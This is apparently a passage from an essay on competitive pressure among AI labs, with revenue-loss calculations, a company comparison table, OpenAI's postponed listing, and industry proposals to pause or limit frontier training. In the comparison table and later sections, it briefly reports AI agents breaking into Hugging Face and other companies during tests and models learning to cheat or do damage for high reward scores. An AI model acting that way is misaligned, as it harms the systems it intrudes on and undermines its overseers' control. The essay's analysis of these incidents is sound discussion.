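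The Preparedness Framework offers more direct evidence for competition in its clause about adjusting safeguards when a rival releases a risky model. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to competitive pressure to release models quickly.

### What a four-week delay would cost

A simple calculation shows why a company might worry more about rivals than about the delay itself. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10%, or $5 billion a year. If OpenAI releases it four weeks late, it forgoes

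**$5 billion × 4/52 ≈ $385 million.**

Now suppose a rival uses those four weeks to take 2% of OpenAI's existing revenue permanently. OpenAI would lose $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over five years, which is 13 times the cost of the delay. If OpenAI thought the chance of this was more than about 1 in 13, the risk of losing customers would matter more than the delayed sales.

The result depends heavily on customers leaving permanently. If they came back after six months, OpenAI would lose only $500 million, and the risk of losing them would outweigh the delayed sales only if their departure were more than 77% likely. Many people can switch chatbots in minutes and switch back just as easily. A business that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model may take much longer to return.

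OpenAI's need for capital makes losing revenue even more damaging. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought in late 2026, investors would have paid $25 for every dollar of annualised revenue. If they kept to that ratio, a 2% loss of revenue would reduce OpenAI's value by $25 billion, and it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

Revenue and competition are hard to separate because a better product from a rival threatens OpenAI's revenue. That threat is more serious because OpenAI needs the revenue to attract investors. According to Tech Trenches, Altman linked the two when he told employees that Gemini 3 could create "economic headwinds" for the company.

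When Altman put off advertising during the code red to keep users, revenue and competition favored different choices, at least for a few weeks, which is rare. But a company worried about its next several funding rounds might have made the same choice as one that only wanted to beat Google.

### Comparing the companies

If the need for revenue were the main cause of the pressure to ship products, companies with more money should be more patient. Companies with stronger public-interest controls should have fewer problems if legal structure mattered most.

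| Company | Structure | Need for outside money | Signs of hurry or trouble with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | High; an adjusted operating loss of $1.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Days to test o3; agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | PBC with a separate trust | Lower; an operating loss of about 4 cents per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 | Same-day launch with OpenAI; models attacked real systems during tests |
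| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | Low, because its parent is very profitable | Immediate, wide release of Gemini 3; models broke into three companies during tests |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Depends on SpaceX | One of the rivals OpenAI was reportedly hurrying to match in 2025 |

Lévesque puts Anthropic's operating loss at $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. These figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because the companies count some sales differently and OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out pay in shares. The gap is still far too large for these differences to explain.

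Google had the least need to rush for money, yet it put Gemini 3 into products with billions of users on launch day, including its fastest-ever deployment into Search (Fortune, 2025). *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (Indian Express, 2026) describes the break-ins by Google's models. Having a rich parent company prevented neither a fast launch nor a serious failure in testing. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust did not prevent similar failures, which happened within months of each other.

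OpenAI's history also suggests that structure was not the main cause. It tested GPT-4 and o3 for very different lengths of time, but released both while it was a capped-profit company whose directors had to put the mission first. Between the two releases, it faced more competition and needed more money.

Rivalry fits the comparison best, but the evidence is very weak. Almost any explanation can be made to fit only four companies that also differ in size, products and leadership. All four compete with one another, so the comparison includes no company without rivals. Google and Anthropic also have commercial worries. Google has a search business to protect, and Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in its November filing, according to Fortune.

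The public also knows more about OpenAI's internal discussions than about its rivals', because Musk's lawsuit put years of OpenAI's private messages into the public record and no rival has had comparable exposure.

The testing failures may also have a technical cause. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, both OpenAI and Anthropic partly blamed their reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model can learn to cheat or do damage to get a high score. Companies that train models in similar ways could have similar accidents even if none of them were in a hurry.

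The comparison roughly supports Lévesque's view that these companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", but "the market" could mean either revenue from customers or competition.

Leaders seem to matter less than one might expect. Dario Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, which also releases powerful models quickly. This suggests a more cautious chief executive at OpenAI would have faced much the same pressure. But Altman increased that pressure by committing OpenAI to enormous spending on computers.

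Altman's motives are harder to judge. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer said OpenAI's early history seemed to show "an incredibly ambitious young man" and asked why Altman had personally wanted to start it. Altman answered that he had believed in building AGI before OpenAI existed. He may well have been sincere, but he could also have wanted to be the person who built it.

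### The postponed stock-market listing

A company desperate for capital would normally want to go public as soon as it could. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled one out for that year. He told Fortune that recent safety problems made this "an ill-advised moment" for a listing and that OpenAI felt no pressure to hurry (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

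Safety cannot have been the original reason for delaying the IPO. In late June, before the Hugging Face attack, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might not list until 2027. Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main backers, fell by as much as 13% on the news.

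By September, though, OpenAI was reportedly seeking private funding at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. If it could get that price, it no longer needed to wait for the $1 trillion valuation, which makes Altman's explanation more believable. But it later lowered its target, and by November it still hadn't raised all the money it wanted.

Investors would also have asked about the Hugging Face attack and the investigations that followed, and might have paid less for shares because of them. A listing would have brought many new shareholders watching OpenAI's sales every quarter, so postponing it could have made it easier for OpenAI to slow down. The postponement is evidence that OpenAI could wait for one kind of funding while it looked for another, not that it no longer needed money.

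### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. The same month, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* backed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed". OpenAI also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals. It argued that people would need AI's help to make AI safe, but an automated researcher could also speed up the race.

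In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. In the earlier calculation, if every company waited four weeks, OpenAI would forgo $385 million but no competitor would gain ground on it. If OpenAI waited alone, it would forgo the same amount and could also lose $1 billion a year.

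The petition is some of the best evidence that competition explains the pressure, because it comes from people inside several companies. But blaming competition is convenient for those companies, since it makes their own decisions seem unavoidable.

OpenAI did slow down alone that August because of the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking skills, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs for longer. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the increase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

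These were real sacrifices, but work on products for customers continued, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks after two incidents. Nolan thought the companies were now competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that AI companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of pauses they chose case by case.

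OpenAI kept asking for a wider slowdown in September. Within days of releasing Astra, it was calling for someone to restrain the industry (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). At a staff meeting, Altman also raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A sceptic could say that a company short of chips loses less by agreeing to train fewer models.

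On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that competition did not excuse recklessness. He said OpenAI had slowed down by itself before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The August pause supports him, though it came only after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A score of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman supported limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed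 people's. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

A company that would like to slow down but is afraid to do so alone would make this kind of proposal, as the rivalry explanation predicts. But the proposal requires nothing of OpenAI until others accept it, and it came after customers had disliked GPT-6.2. Shared limits would also restrain rivals with better models. They could help OpenAI's finances too, because it could keep selling its existing models while spending less on training new ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued in December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

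On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the delay, unlike OpenAI's August pause, did not follow an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

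Critics doubted that the delay would achieve much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted a much longer pause and an international agreement. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that Anthropic sometimes gives up near-term gains for safety, but argued that it also encourages others to race by staying near the front.

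Amodei's decision is the best evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. But if leading companies are usually a few months apart, one that is ahead can wait six weeks and probably stay ahead. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet accepted a delay that it expected would make it lose the lead.
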